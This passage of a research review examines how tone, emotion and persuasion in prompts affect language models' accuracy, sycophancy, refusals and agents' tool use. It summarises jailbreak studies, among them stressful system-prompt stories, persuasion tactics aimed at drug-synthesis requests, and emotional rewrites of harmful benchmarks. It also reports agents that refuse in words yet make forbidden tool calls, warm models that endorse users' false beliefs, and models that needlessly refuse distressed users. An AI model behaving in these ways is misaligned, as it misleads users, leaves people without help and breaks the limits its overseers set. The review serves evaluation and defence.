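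Emotional openings have similarly small effects. On arithmetic word problems, Zhao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% with no opening and between 94.6% and 95.4% with each of six emotions. On medical questions, "extremely" afraid or angry openings had little more effect than "slightly" afraid or angry ones, and openings written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Scores changed more on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. Paraphrasing the arithmetic problem reduced accuracy far more than adding an emotional sentence. The paraphrased version for surprise lowered each of the four models' scores by at least six points. A paraphrase can make the numbers or the question itself less clear, so that drop may have little to do with emotion.

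### What a small set of questions can show

In the February 2026 rerun of the 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 92% with very rude prompts and 84% with neutral ones, a difference of four questions. Even if the results differed on only those four questions, and the model got all four right only with the very rude prompts, chance alone would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight.

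Repeating the test does not solve this, because each run uses the same questions. Flash Lite gave effectively the same answers in all ten runs, so ten runs provided no more information than one. Other models' answers vary from run to run, so averaging gives a more precise score for those questions, but it reveals very little about how the models would handle new ones.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dobariya and Kumar compared threats with neutral prompts across ten runs and found a statistically significant advantage of 1.3 points, which is seven or eight questions out of 570. Cai and colleagues instead calculated uncertainty from the variation between questions. With 431 science questions, their margins of error ranged from about 1.1 to 1.9 points either way. By that standard, a 1.3-point advantage could easily disappear on a new set of questions. The breakdown by subject is even weaker evidence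 because each subject has only ten questions. The swings of 18 to 23 points that Dobariya and Kumar report in the most tone-sensitive subjects amount to about two questions per subject.

The larger effects are better supported. Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones question by question for Flash Lite. Flattery reduced accuracy by 10.4 points relative to neutral prompts, threats by 6.7 and very rude wording by 3.9, all more than chance would readily explain. Polite, very polite and mildly rude prompts did not reliably change accuracy. GPT-5 nano answered about 63 fewer questions correctly when threatened, far too many for an unlucky selection of questions to explain.

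Cai and colleagues made 54 comparisons within single subjects. Four were statistically significant, but two or three would be expected by chance alone. They conclude that the effects mostly fade when they pool subjects. The differences do get smaller, but their firmest result is a pooled one. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points higher (plus or minus 1.2) with neutral prompts than with very rude ones across 1,015 humanities questions.

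Testing more questions also doesn't make up for testing only a few wordings. Cai and colleagues used one very polite opening and one very rude one. They measured how three models respond to those two openings, and a different insult might have had a different effect.

### Answer length and running costs

In Kumar and Dobariya's July study, tone changed the length of replies much more than their accuracy. Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one, with slightly lower accuracy after the polite one. The paper gives this variation as 44.3%, dividing the difference by the larger number. Companies usually charge for a model by the token, and tokens in the reply are the main cost, so switching from the neutral opening to the polite one makes the reply cost about 80% more. GPT-4o's replies varied less, from 223 tokens after the rude opening to 291 after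 the flattering one.

Tone may not explain most of this. The rude opening told the model not to add extra text, the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully, and the neutral one asked for a single letter. These instructions concern length or effort, so they are content rather than tone. Yin and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they asked for summaries of two or three sentences at every level of politeness. In English, the summaries generally got shorter as the instructions became less polite, although GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote more again when the instructions were extremely rude.

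Shorter reasoning sometimes led to wrong answers. Flash Lite answered 25 questions correctly after the neutral opening but incorrectly after the rude one, and Kumar and Dobariya attribute about 20 of these errors to shortcuts that led to a plausible wrong option. In one physics problem, the model used 435 tokens after the rude opening and applied a standard formula that did not fit, whereas after the neutral opening it used 10,358 tokens and worked out the answer in full. But a shorter reply is not always worse. One business ethics question was missing some statements, and after the rude opening the model concluded that it could not determine the answer, which was marked wrong. After the neutral opening, it guessed the missing statements and happened to be right.

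### Why the best tone differs between models

Some of the disagreement about which tone is best is probably noise. GPT-4o did best with very rude prompts in the 50-question pilot, with neutral prompts on the 570 questions, and with rude prompts when it had to show its reasoning. Neutral prompts fell from first place in the second test to last in the third. Since the best tone can change this much within one model, only a large difference between two models needs a special explanation.

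The differences for flattery and threats are large enough to need an explanation. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone affects how much effort a model puts into a question. They think a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, while GPT-5 nano treats it as a possible attack and diverts effort to safety checks. They acknowledge that this is speculative. Part of their argument is that the Gemini models send each token to a selection of specialised components, but this routing determines which components process a token, not how long the model reasons. Their finding that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones fits the idea better, although threats made Flash Lite less accurate.

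The July study partly tests whether threats had helped Gemini 2.5 Flash by prompting more hidden reasoning, because Kumar and Dobariya turned that reasoning off in the Gemini models. The advantage disappeared, which fits that explanation. Threatening prompts scored 88.6%, below neutral ones at 90.1%. However, the researchers also changed the openings and asked for visible reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. The original advantage was also small and may have been due to chance.

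A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that a model that must answer immediately with one letter has no chance to correct itself if the opening misleads it, and small models are easier to mislead. Working through the question gives the model that chance. This would explain why the spreads for GPT-5 nano and Flash Lite fell so much with reasoning, but not why flattery hurt Flash Lite most and threats hurt GPT-5 nano most. Differences in how Google and OpenAI trained the two models are an obvious possible reason, but nobody outside the companies can easily test it.

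### Warm models and sad users

A question with four fixed options gives a model little opportunity to please the user. In ordinary conversation, people often say what they believe, and a model can make a mistake by agreeing with them when they are wrong. Both the user's tone and the tone the developer gives the model matter here.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the final version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral Small.

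The original and warm versions answered open questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers modified some questions by adding a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes. They also added false beliefs, as when a user asks for the capital of France and suggests London. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human grades.

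| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. The range in the paper's summary, 10 to 30 points, is well above the average for a question alone. Sadness had the clearest effect of any single tone, adding about 4.5 points to the accuracy lost to warmth, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. Perhaps correcting a sad person conflicts with comforting them in a way that correcting an angry person does not. That would fit the steering experiment in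 which Claude encouraged a user's delusion after researchers made it more "loving".

Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the decline. This seems to conflict with the later control in the previous section, where training without any rewriting also caused much of the decline. The two results may be compatible, because the cold replies were also direct and concise, which could have protected accuracy. Either way, it is uncertain how much of the 7.4 points is due to warmth.

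Developers can produce a weaker version of the effect without any training by telling a model in the system prompt to be warm. In three of the models, this instruction caused smaller and less consistent losses, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama when the user also stated a false belief. This is the most important result for tonal priming because the effect requires only a system prompt.

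Developers who run only ordinary tests might not notice that a warm model is less reliable. On MMLU and school-level arithmetic, the warm models performed about as well as the originals, apart from the smaller Llama, which scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

### Polite requests for disinformation

Users may also want false content. *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI models by asking them to write social media posts for a fictional character who spreads disinformation. The posts covered 11 topics, including vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Each request had polite, neutral and impolite versions, and the researchers also varied the system prompt for the two newer models. Two of the researchers checked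 all 19,800 posts, or 1,100 for each percentage in the table. They counted a post as disinformation if any of it was false or misleading, even if the model added a warning.

| Model and system prompt | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, neutral role | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, helpful role | 96% | 96% | 94% |
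| GPT-4, neutral role | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, helpful role | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The largest changes are reductions after impolite requests, although the paper's title refers to amplification. Politeness added at most 17 points, and almost nothing for GPT-4, which complied nearly every time anyway. In GPT-3.5, the effect of tone largely disappeared when the system prompt described the model as helpful. The paper describes that role in two ways, one of which would have given the model a legitimate purpose for the task. If the researchers used that version, the prompt's effect came partly from the stated purpose and not only from the friendlier role.

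The wording of the requests is another weakness, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 write both and told it to make the polite one likely to succeed and the impolite one unlikely to. They used only one wording for each tone, so the 1,100 posts reliably show how a model responded to that impolite request but not how it responds to impoliteness in general. The impolite request also expressed impatience, which mixes rudeness with urgency.

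All four models are old. OpenAI had withdrawn the two davinci models by the time the paper appeared, and the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from June 2023. Newer models could refuse more often, which would give tone more opportunity to affect whether they comply, but this study can't show whether it does. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) found that special prompting was not crucial because the models it tested broadly complied with plain requests. A manipulator has little use for tone when a model already complies.

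### What a manipulator could gain

Most manipulators want a particular answer, and lowering a model's accuracy doesn't produce one. If flattery reduces Flash Lite's score on exam questions by ten points, the extra mistakes occur wherever the model is weak. A less accurate model might suit someone who wants another person's assistant to work badly, though none of these studies tested tone in a document that the assistant reads. Tone is also an inefficient way to raise a company's bill through long replies, since anyone can ask for those directly.

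Agreement is more useful to a manipulator, because the person who states a false belief determines which error the model makes. Users could get a warm model to endorse a false claim and then show the endorsement to other people. A company could give its sales chatbot a warm system prompt so that it agrees with customers who are talking themselves into a purchase. This would work best on sad customers, according to evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues. It would still fail often, and model developers may have reduced the effect since 2024.

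Asking politely for disinformation works about as well as asking twice. GPT-3.5 complied with 77% of neutral requests and 94% of polite ones. If attempts were independent, two neutral requests would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Politeness is therefore almost no help to someone who wants one false post. It would save some failed attempts for someone who wants thousands, but only with a model that refuses fairly often and complies more when asked politely.

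A manipulator also can't assume that a tone that worked on one model will work on another. The same set of threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered GPT-5 nano's by 11.1. Zhao and colleagues trained a program to pick emotional openings, but training it required a large set of questions with known answers and the model's response to each question under all six emotions. The gains were modest, and some of the benefit may have come from having several wordings to choose from, since the study didn't test a choice among six unemotional openings. A manipulator using this method would have to collect such data for each model they targeted, and probably again whenever its developer released a new version.

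## When tone weakens refusals and when it strengthens them

A stressful story in the system prompt makes some models help with about one more harmful request in every hundred. Some studies report increases of 16 or even 57 percentage points, but most of that comes from persuasion or repeated attempts rather than tone. A user's distress can also have the opposite effect and make a model refuse harmless requests.

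### Stressful stories in the system prompt

Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *FreakOut-LLM*, tested whether a stressful setting unrelated to the request weakens refusals. They put a first-person story of about 200 tokens in the system prompt, then sent a harmful request in its usual plain wording as the user's message. Five stories were stressful, on subjects such as combat, a hurricane and a road accident, and six were relaxing. Two neutral texts of similar length dealt with legislatures and vacuum cleaners. Ten models received all 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with each text and with no system prompt. A classifier trained to recognise harmful help judged the replies without seeing the story.

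| System prompt | Requests sent | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 1.81% |
| Neutral text | 10,400 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing story | 31,200 | 1.61% |
| Stressful story | 26,000 | 2.61% |

According to the paper's abstract, stressful text increases harmful replies by 65% compared with neutral text. This is an increase of one percentage point, or ten more harmful replies per thousand requests. Compared with no system prompt, the increase is 0.8 points.

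One or two unusual stories are unlikely to have produced the result, even though only five stories were stressful. Kuznetsov and colleagues give the rates for individual stories for the five open models. In the short versions behind the main result, every stressful story had a higher rate (3.2% to 4.2%) than every relaxing or neutral text (2.0% to 2.7%). If stress made no difference, those five would all rank highest by chance only once in 1,287 times. The groups overlapped in the longer versions, where one stressful story had a rate of 2.85% and one relaxing story had a rate of 3.04%.

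The stories seem to weaken refusals, but not purely through their tone, because they describe frightening events as well as conveying fear. A version that recounted the same hurricane in flat language would have separated the effect of the events from that of the tone. The relaxing stories are just as odd in a system prompt but didn't change refusals, which helps to rule out the explanation that unfamiliar text weakens refusals simply by being unlike the material in safety training.

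Kuznetsov and colleagues also argue that the models' measured distress predicts harmful compliance. They scored the open models on five psychological questionnaires, using the probabilities the models gave to each answer, and found correlations of at least 0.70 with harmful compliance across the stories. However, the stressful stories produced high distress scores and high compliance, while the rest produced low levels of both, which is enough to create a strong correlation. Among the ten versions of the stressful stories alone, none of the four distress scales correlates positively with harmful compliance. The evidence therefore shows a difference between stressful and other text, but not that more stress leads to more harmful compliance.

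Five models had statistically significant increases. Qwen3 8B rose from 1.25% to 3.77% and Llama 3.1 8B from 6.44% to 8.69%, while Mistral Medium 3.1, Command R7B and Gemini 3 Flash rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that safety training may partly protect GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast from emotional manipulation, but their data can't show this. The published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 imply about 2 harmful replies in 1,040 after neutral text and 11 in 2,600 after stressful stories. The rate roughly doubled, a larger relative increase than Llama's, but with so few cases the true effect could be anything from a halving to a tenfold rise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that small evaluations give wide margins of error and unreliable comparisons, and it applies this warning to rare events. Haiku's harmful replies were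 rare enough for the same problem to arise even with thousands of requests.

Low rates are also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the relation:

$$\text{measured rate} = d\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

Here *t* is the true share of harmful replies, *d* is the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of other replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful after both kinds of text, and the judge catches 95% of them. If it wrongly flags 0.64% of the rest after neutral text and 1.68% after stressful stories, the measured rates would be 1.58% and 2.61%, as in the table, even though the model is no more willing to help. A reply that picks up violent detail from a combat story could plausibly mislead the judge. Kuznetsov and colleagues don't report checking the judge's labels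 against human readers, so some of the one-point rise may come from misjudged replies.

In a finished product, the developer is best placed to exploit this effect, since users of a chatbot normally can't edit its system prompt. A developer could also cause it by accident. For example, a company that builds an assistant for an emergency line has good reasons to describe emergencies in the system prompt, but it should check that this doesn't weaken the model's refusals.

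### Eleven tones and eleven attempts

The 57-point figure comes from Panda and Rai. They took 512 harmful requests from three public collections and expressed each one in eleven tones, first by inserting it into a fixed template and then by having GPT-4.1 rewrite it. The largest rise was in a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. On the 200 requests from HarmBench, its harmful compliance rate rose from 7% with the original wording to 64.5% with the rewrites.

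On HarmBench, the average attack success rate across the sixteen models was 10.4% for the original requests, 19.8% for the templates and 36.1% for the rewrites, but the breakdown by tone averages 7.4%. As the first section noted, the higher figures probably count a request as a success if any of its eleven versions worked.

The percentages support this. Every HarmBench rate for the templates and rewrites is a multiple of 0.5%, or one request in 200. Expressing 200 requests in eleven tones produces 2,200 messages, and percentages of 2,200 would rarely all be multiples of 0.5%. Panda and Rai don't state this rule, but they explain the large rises by saying that at least one style succeeds where the original wording fails.

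Counting this way raises the rate even if tone has no effect. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, at least one of eleven attempts succeeds in 1 − 0.97¹¹ = 28.5% of cases. A table would show a rise from 3% to 28.5% that came entirely from repeated attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some requests are easier to get through than others, so the increase is usually smaller than the formula implies. At the average success rate of 7.4% per tone, the formula gives 57%, while the rewrites achieved 36%.

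Chouldechova and colleagues found that repetition alone can rival elaborate attacks. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary widely, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best method succeeded for 88% of requests to this model and most of the others for less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a method that needs 50 attempts should at least succeed more often than 50 plain requests. Similarly, if attempts were independent, at least one of two requests after neutral text would succeed 3.1% of the time, more often than one request after a stressful story.

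Panda and Rai's experiment needs a slightly different control. They set their models to choose the most probable token every time, so repeating a message word for word would mostly return the same reply, and a new attempt requires new wording. A fair comparison would give the attacker eleven unemotional paraphrases of each request and count a success in the same way. Without those paraphrases, the experiment can't show how much of the rise from 10% to 36% is due to tone.

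The breakdown by tone avoids the problem because each tone gets one attempt per request. On HarmBench, curious wording succeeded most often (13.8%), followed by fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%). Angry, scolding, threatening and passive-aggressive wording each succeeded between 2.3% and 4.4% of the time. The original wording succeeded 10.4% of the time. If these rates are comparable, only three of the eleven tones weakened refusals, by at most 3.4 points, and hostile tones strengthened them. This agrees with the earlier finding that impolite requests drew less disinformation from GPT-3.5.

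The figures for fear also show how a change of wording can look more powerful than it is. Fearful versions succeeded on 13.2% of requests, including 9.7% where the original wording had failed and 3.5% where it had also succeeded. The original wording succeeded on 10.4%, so the fearful versions must have failed on 6.9% where it had worked. An attacker who can try both wordings gains the 9.7% without losing the 6.9%, but a single fearful message is only 2.8 percentage points more likely to succeed than a single plain one.

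These comparisons with the original wording assume a particular denominator for Panda and Rai's success rates, and their results on another collection, JailbreakHub, give some reason to doubt that assumption. The original JailbreakHub requests succeeded 32% of the time on average, while no tone scored above 12.8%. Many of those requests probably contain tricks that people had already used to get past refusals, and rewording could break the tricks. Panda and Rai's defence supports this explanation, because restating such requests in flat language also cut the success rate sharply. But the low figures could also mean that the breakdown by tone uses a larger denominator than the other tables, in which case every tone's true rate would be higher than it appears. The ranking of tones would stay the same, but it would be unclear which tones beat the original wording.

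Templates raised the average by 9 points and rewrites by 26. A template adds a tone around the request but leaves the request intact, whereas in the rewrites GPT-4.1 was free to rephrase the request itself. Panda and Rai think the rewrites worked better because they sound more like ordinary speech. They instructed GPT-4.1 to preserve the meaning, but a compassionate or fearful rewrite can easily describe the harmful act more gently or imply an innocent purpose. A model that responded to those changes would be responding to content rather than tone.

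### Praise compared with other persuasion

Giving a model reasons to comply has a larger effect than praising it. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven persuasion principles from social psychology on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They asked the models for help making regulated drugs and, for each principle, compared a message that used it with a control message of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, drug, principle and message type, 126,000 in total. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

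Only one of the seven principles, "liking", is close to tone. It relied on praise and raised compliance from 19% to 26%, one of the two smallest effects. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, and in one case included a remark that the user was trying to butter them up. The largest effect came from "commitment", which gets the model to agree to a lesser request before the real one. It raised compliance from 47% to 83%, but it depends on an earlier exchange and would work in any tone.

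These results are hard to compare with those for stressful stories in percentage points, because the starting rates are so different. An increase of seven points is large when the starting rate is 1.58% but small when it is 50%. Odds ratios take the starting rate into account. The odds of compliance are the compliance rate divided by the refusal rate, and the odds ratio is how many times larger those odds become.

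| Change | Compliance without it | Compliance with it | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressful story instead of neutral text | 1.58% | 2.61% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| All seven persuasion principles | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 1.9 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |

By this measure, praise and stressful stories have similar effects, and the difference between one point and seven mostly reflects how firmly the models refused to begin with. Meincke and colleagues chose drugs for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it means the 16-point rise applies to requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance. The rise in points would probably be much smaller for requests that models almost always refuse.

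The 18,000 conversations about praise all rely on one pair of messages, adapted to each drug, so they provide little evidence about praise in general. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles for much the same reason. Their controls show how much incidental wording can affect compliance. Each of the seven control messages left out the principle being tested and asked the same models about the same drugs, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point gap that is more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

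Meincke and colleagues conclude that models which reason before they answer are more resistant to persuasion than older ones. In their preliminary study, persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. But that study included an easier request, insulting the user, and in the main study they didn't test the same models with reasoning turned off. The smaller effect in the main study could come from reasoning, better safety training or the choice of requests.

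### Distressed users with harmless requests

The results so far all concern harmful requests, but tone affects refusals most clearly when the request is harmless. Miao and colleagues, whose calm and distressed openings the first section described, drew 256 requests of each kind from four public sets. They used half of each group to develop their method and half to evaluate it. To avoid relying on a single phrasing, they wrote 48 pairs of openings that expressed distress in six ways, from naming the feeling to describing a knotted stomach.

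| Model | Benign refusal rate, calm | Benign refusal rate, distressed | Harmful compliance rate, calm | Harmful compliance rate, distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 22.9% | 0% | 0.5% |

A distressed tone quadrupled Qwen's rate of needless refusals. Llama's rate rose by three points, only a handful of the 128 harmless requests, which could be due to chance. Because the openings varied, this is stronger evidence about distress than most studies provide about any tone, but only for Qwen.

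The size of Qwen's increase depends on who classifies the replies. When the researchers sorted replies to 128 distressed harmless requests by type, 18 of Qwen's (14%) and 30 of Llama's (23%) gave no real answer. Qwen's 14% is lower than the 22.9% in the table but still well above its 5.7% for calm requests, though the researchers don't report sorting the calm replies in the same way. Good responses acknowledged the user's feelings and also answered the question, which Qwen did in 61 of the 128 cases and Llama in 30.

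The harmless requests behind these rates come from sets built to expose needless refusals, and many of them resemble harmful requests, such as the one about writing a story that involves a deception. That resemblance already gives a model some reason to refuse, and adding distress seems to make a refusal more likely. A question about how long rice keeps in the fridge gives it no such reason, so the rates don't mean that a fifth of distressed people fail to get an answer to an ordinary question. People whose real problems sound dangerous are the most likely to be refused needlessly, for example someone who is frightened about a medication and asks how much of it is too much.

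Caution may be partly right when a distressed person asks about doses, because that person may be at risk and a considerate reply would take that into account. Miao and colleagues' matched design shows that distress changed the answer, but whether the change was a mistake depends on the request. For fiction writing, the change was plainly a mistake. For some other requests, a more careful answer could be better, although a bare refusal would still leave the person without help.

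### Why distress doesn't act like high arousal

Distress is an agitated state, so it should be high in arousal. Yet when Sun and colleagues steered Llama towards higher arousal, it refused less, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Distressed wording may not raise arousal inside the model, which could partly explain the apparent conflict with Miao and colleagues' result. The negative statements that Sun and colleagues put before requests lowered arousal, and if Miao and colleagues' distressed openings do too, their result agrees with the steering experiments. But statements about misfortune might suggest sadness more than agitation, and Miao and colleagues didn't measure where their openings fall on the arousal axis. Placing the 48 pairs on that axis would be a simple test of this explanation.

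Ordinary distressed wording shifts Llama's odds of opening with a refusal word far less than steering does, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and word lists. Both measured the log odds of opening with a refusal word rather than a helpful one. Distressed openings raised this measure by 0.73 in Llama, which doubles the odds, and by 3.23 in Qwen, which multiplies them by about 25. The larger shift in Qwen fits its much larger rise in refusals. Steering Llama towards high arousal at a moderate strength lowered the log odds by 5.63, and even then the model still refused most harmful requests.

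The findings on stress and distress also appear to conflict. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that stressful stories weakened refusals, while Miao and colleagues found that distressed openings strengthened them. Differences between models can't explain this, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and Qwen was strongly affected in both.

The two results could both be true of the same model. Kuznetsov and colleagues sent only harmful requests, so they couldn't have detected needless refusals. Miao and colleagues evaluated only 128 harmful requests per model, so the 2.5-point rise that Kuznetsov and colleagues found in Qwen would amount to about three requests. Miao and colleagues found one, which is too small a difference to tell the results apart. Emotional text might make Qwen worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so that it makes more mistakes of both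 kinds. That would be worse than a general shift towards caution or compliance, because developers couldn't correct it by making the model stricter or more lenient. No experiment has yet measured both kinds of mistake with enough requests to test this possibility.

The position of the emotional text may also matter. Miao and colleagues put the distress in the user's message, where it clearly comes from the person asking. Developers train models to treat vulnerable users carefully, and some of the refusals recommended a mental health professional. A first-person story in the system prompt doesn't identify anyone as vulnerable, and the model may treat it as part of its own situation. This fits the evidence that Claude represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the same distressed sentences in the user's message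 or the system prompt, with both harmful and harmless requests.

In Panda and Rai's results, fearful wording was among the most successful tones on HarmBench at 13.2%, while desperate wording scored only 4.7%. Both express distress, so they should have had similar effects if only the user's vulnerability mattered. Pleading may resemble the pressure that safety training teaches models to resist, whereas a fearful rewrite may sound like a request for protection. It is equally possible that GPT-4.1 changed the requests more in one tone than in the other. Either way, knowing that a prompt expresses distress is not enough to predict what a model will do.

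### Evidence on newer models

None of these experiments covers the strongest current models. The newest models tested are cheaper ones from 2025, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the clearest evidence of needless refusals comes from Qwen3 8B, which is far smaller than a leading commercial model. No one appears to have published a test of how tone affects refusals in models released in the second half of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

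Developers publish related measurements. In its July 2026 safety report on Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models and a high rate of safe replies to harmful requests. These averages are encouraging, but Qwen3 8B also had a low rate of needless refusal, 5.7%, until the requests expressed distress. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by repeating attacks that had worked in earlier testing and running new automated ones. These attacks may well include emotional wording, but an overall success rate wouldn't show what the wording contributed.

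Tests for distressed users often don't check whether a distressed tone makes a model less likely to answer a harmless question. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it added evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance, which check whether replies contain content that its policies disallow. A model could pass by never saying anything harmful to a distressed person and still leave their question unanswered. To detect that failure, a developer has to send the same harmless request in a calm and a distressed tone and compare the answers.

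Newer products also make refusals harder to trace to the model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and accepts that they will block some harmless cybersecurity requests. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Even if an attacker's tone persuades the model to comply, a classifier could still block the reply. If a frightened user is refused, the cause might be a classifier, the model or the status of their account, and an outside researcher who sees only the final reply can't tell which.

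## Agents that act through tools

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as email or a file system, and a program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. Based on that result, the model writes either another request or a final reply, which ends the loop.

Tone has more serious effects when a model can act through tools. If an urgent message persuades a chat model to do something it shouldn't, the model only produces text that somebody still has to use, whereas an agent can send an email or delete a file itself. Agents also read a lot of text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, so a stranger's tone can affect them.

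### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can refuse a request in its reply and still make the tool call that carries it out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models in simulated workplaces where users tried to get sensitive data that the agent had no permission to fetch. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79%) it had also made a forbidden tool call. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. A safety reminder in the system prompt made forbidden calls less common, but there were still 219 cases across the six models in which the model refused in its reply and made a forbidden call.

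Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusals by the model's last message, after the tool calls had ended, so some models may have fetched the records before declining to pass them on. That is better than passing them on but still a breach. In other cases, the model noticed the problem but went ahead. An automated classifier put 222 of Claude's 254 failures in this group. In one, Claude identified the attempt at manipulation in its reasoning but requested the passwords anyway, leaving the system's access controls to decide whether to allow the request.

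*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open models responded to similar requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. In four of the models, internal activity along a direction associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring this activity to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from making any call.

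These failures may occur because developers mainly train models to refuse in text. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training several small open models on written refusals sometimes carried over to tool calls. It also stopped other models from using tools for harmless requests.

Gupta and colleagues also tried a version of each request with more pressure or with wording typical of attempts to bypass refusals. The share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls rose from 52% to 66% in Qwen3 14B and from 29% to 35% in Mistral 7B. It stayed the same in two models and fell slightly in the fifth. Because this version mixes pressure with other tricks, the results can't isolate the effect of tone.

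### Six ways of making a request in Korean

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) comes closer to isolating tone. Kim took 52 harmful tasks from an existing test for agents, paired each with a harmless task on a related topic and adapted them all to Korean, which systematically marks politeness and social rank. Each request came in six forms, including a neutral one with no added wording. The other five each added a fixed opening that made the request polite, indirect or urgent, invoked a superior's authority, or promised that the user would take responsibility.

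Three sizes of the open model Qwen3 each received every request three times with simulated tools and three times without. For the runs with tools, a program checked the model's actions against safety rules written in advance, so those results don't depend on another model's judgement. Each percentage in the table covers 156 runs.

| Request form | Violations, 8B | Violations, 14B | Violations, 32B | Harmless tasks completed, 8B | Harmless tasks completed, 14B | Harmless tasks completed, 32B |
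|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 11.5% | 10.9% | 55.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 67.3% | 26.3% | 59.0% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 36.5% | 25.6% | 52.6% |
| Authority | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 78.8% | 24.4% | 63.5% |
| Urgent | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% | 64.1% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| User takes responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 94.2% | 39.7% | 42.3% |

When the models had no tools, Kim detected no unsafe replies to any form of the prompt. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the scoring program only checked for phrases typical of compliance or refusal. When the models had tools, the urgent form had the highest violation rate in all three. In the largest model, it led to violations in 24 of 156 runs, compared with 8 for the neutral form.

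Besides setting a tone, the urgent opening told the agent to leave procedural checks until later, so an agent that then skipped a check was following an instruction. For harmful requests, the information about the environment also included a label naming the request form, so the models may have responded to the label as well as the wording. The polite form, which is the closest to pure tone, had no consistent effect on violations, which rose slightly in the two smaller models and fell from eight runs to three in the largest.

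Kim ran another experiment that compared an urgent opening, which told the agent to follow the necessary procedures, with an opening of similar length.

| Model | Urgent, checks postponed | Urgent, procedures kept | Comparison opening |
|---|---|---|---|
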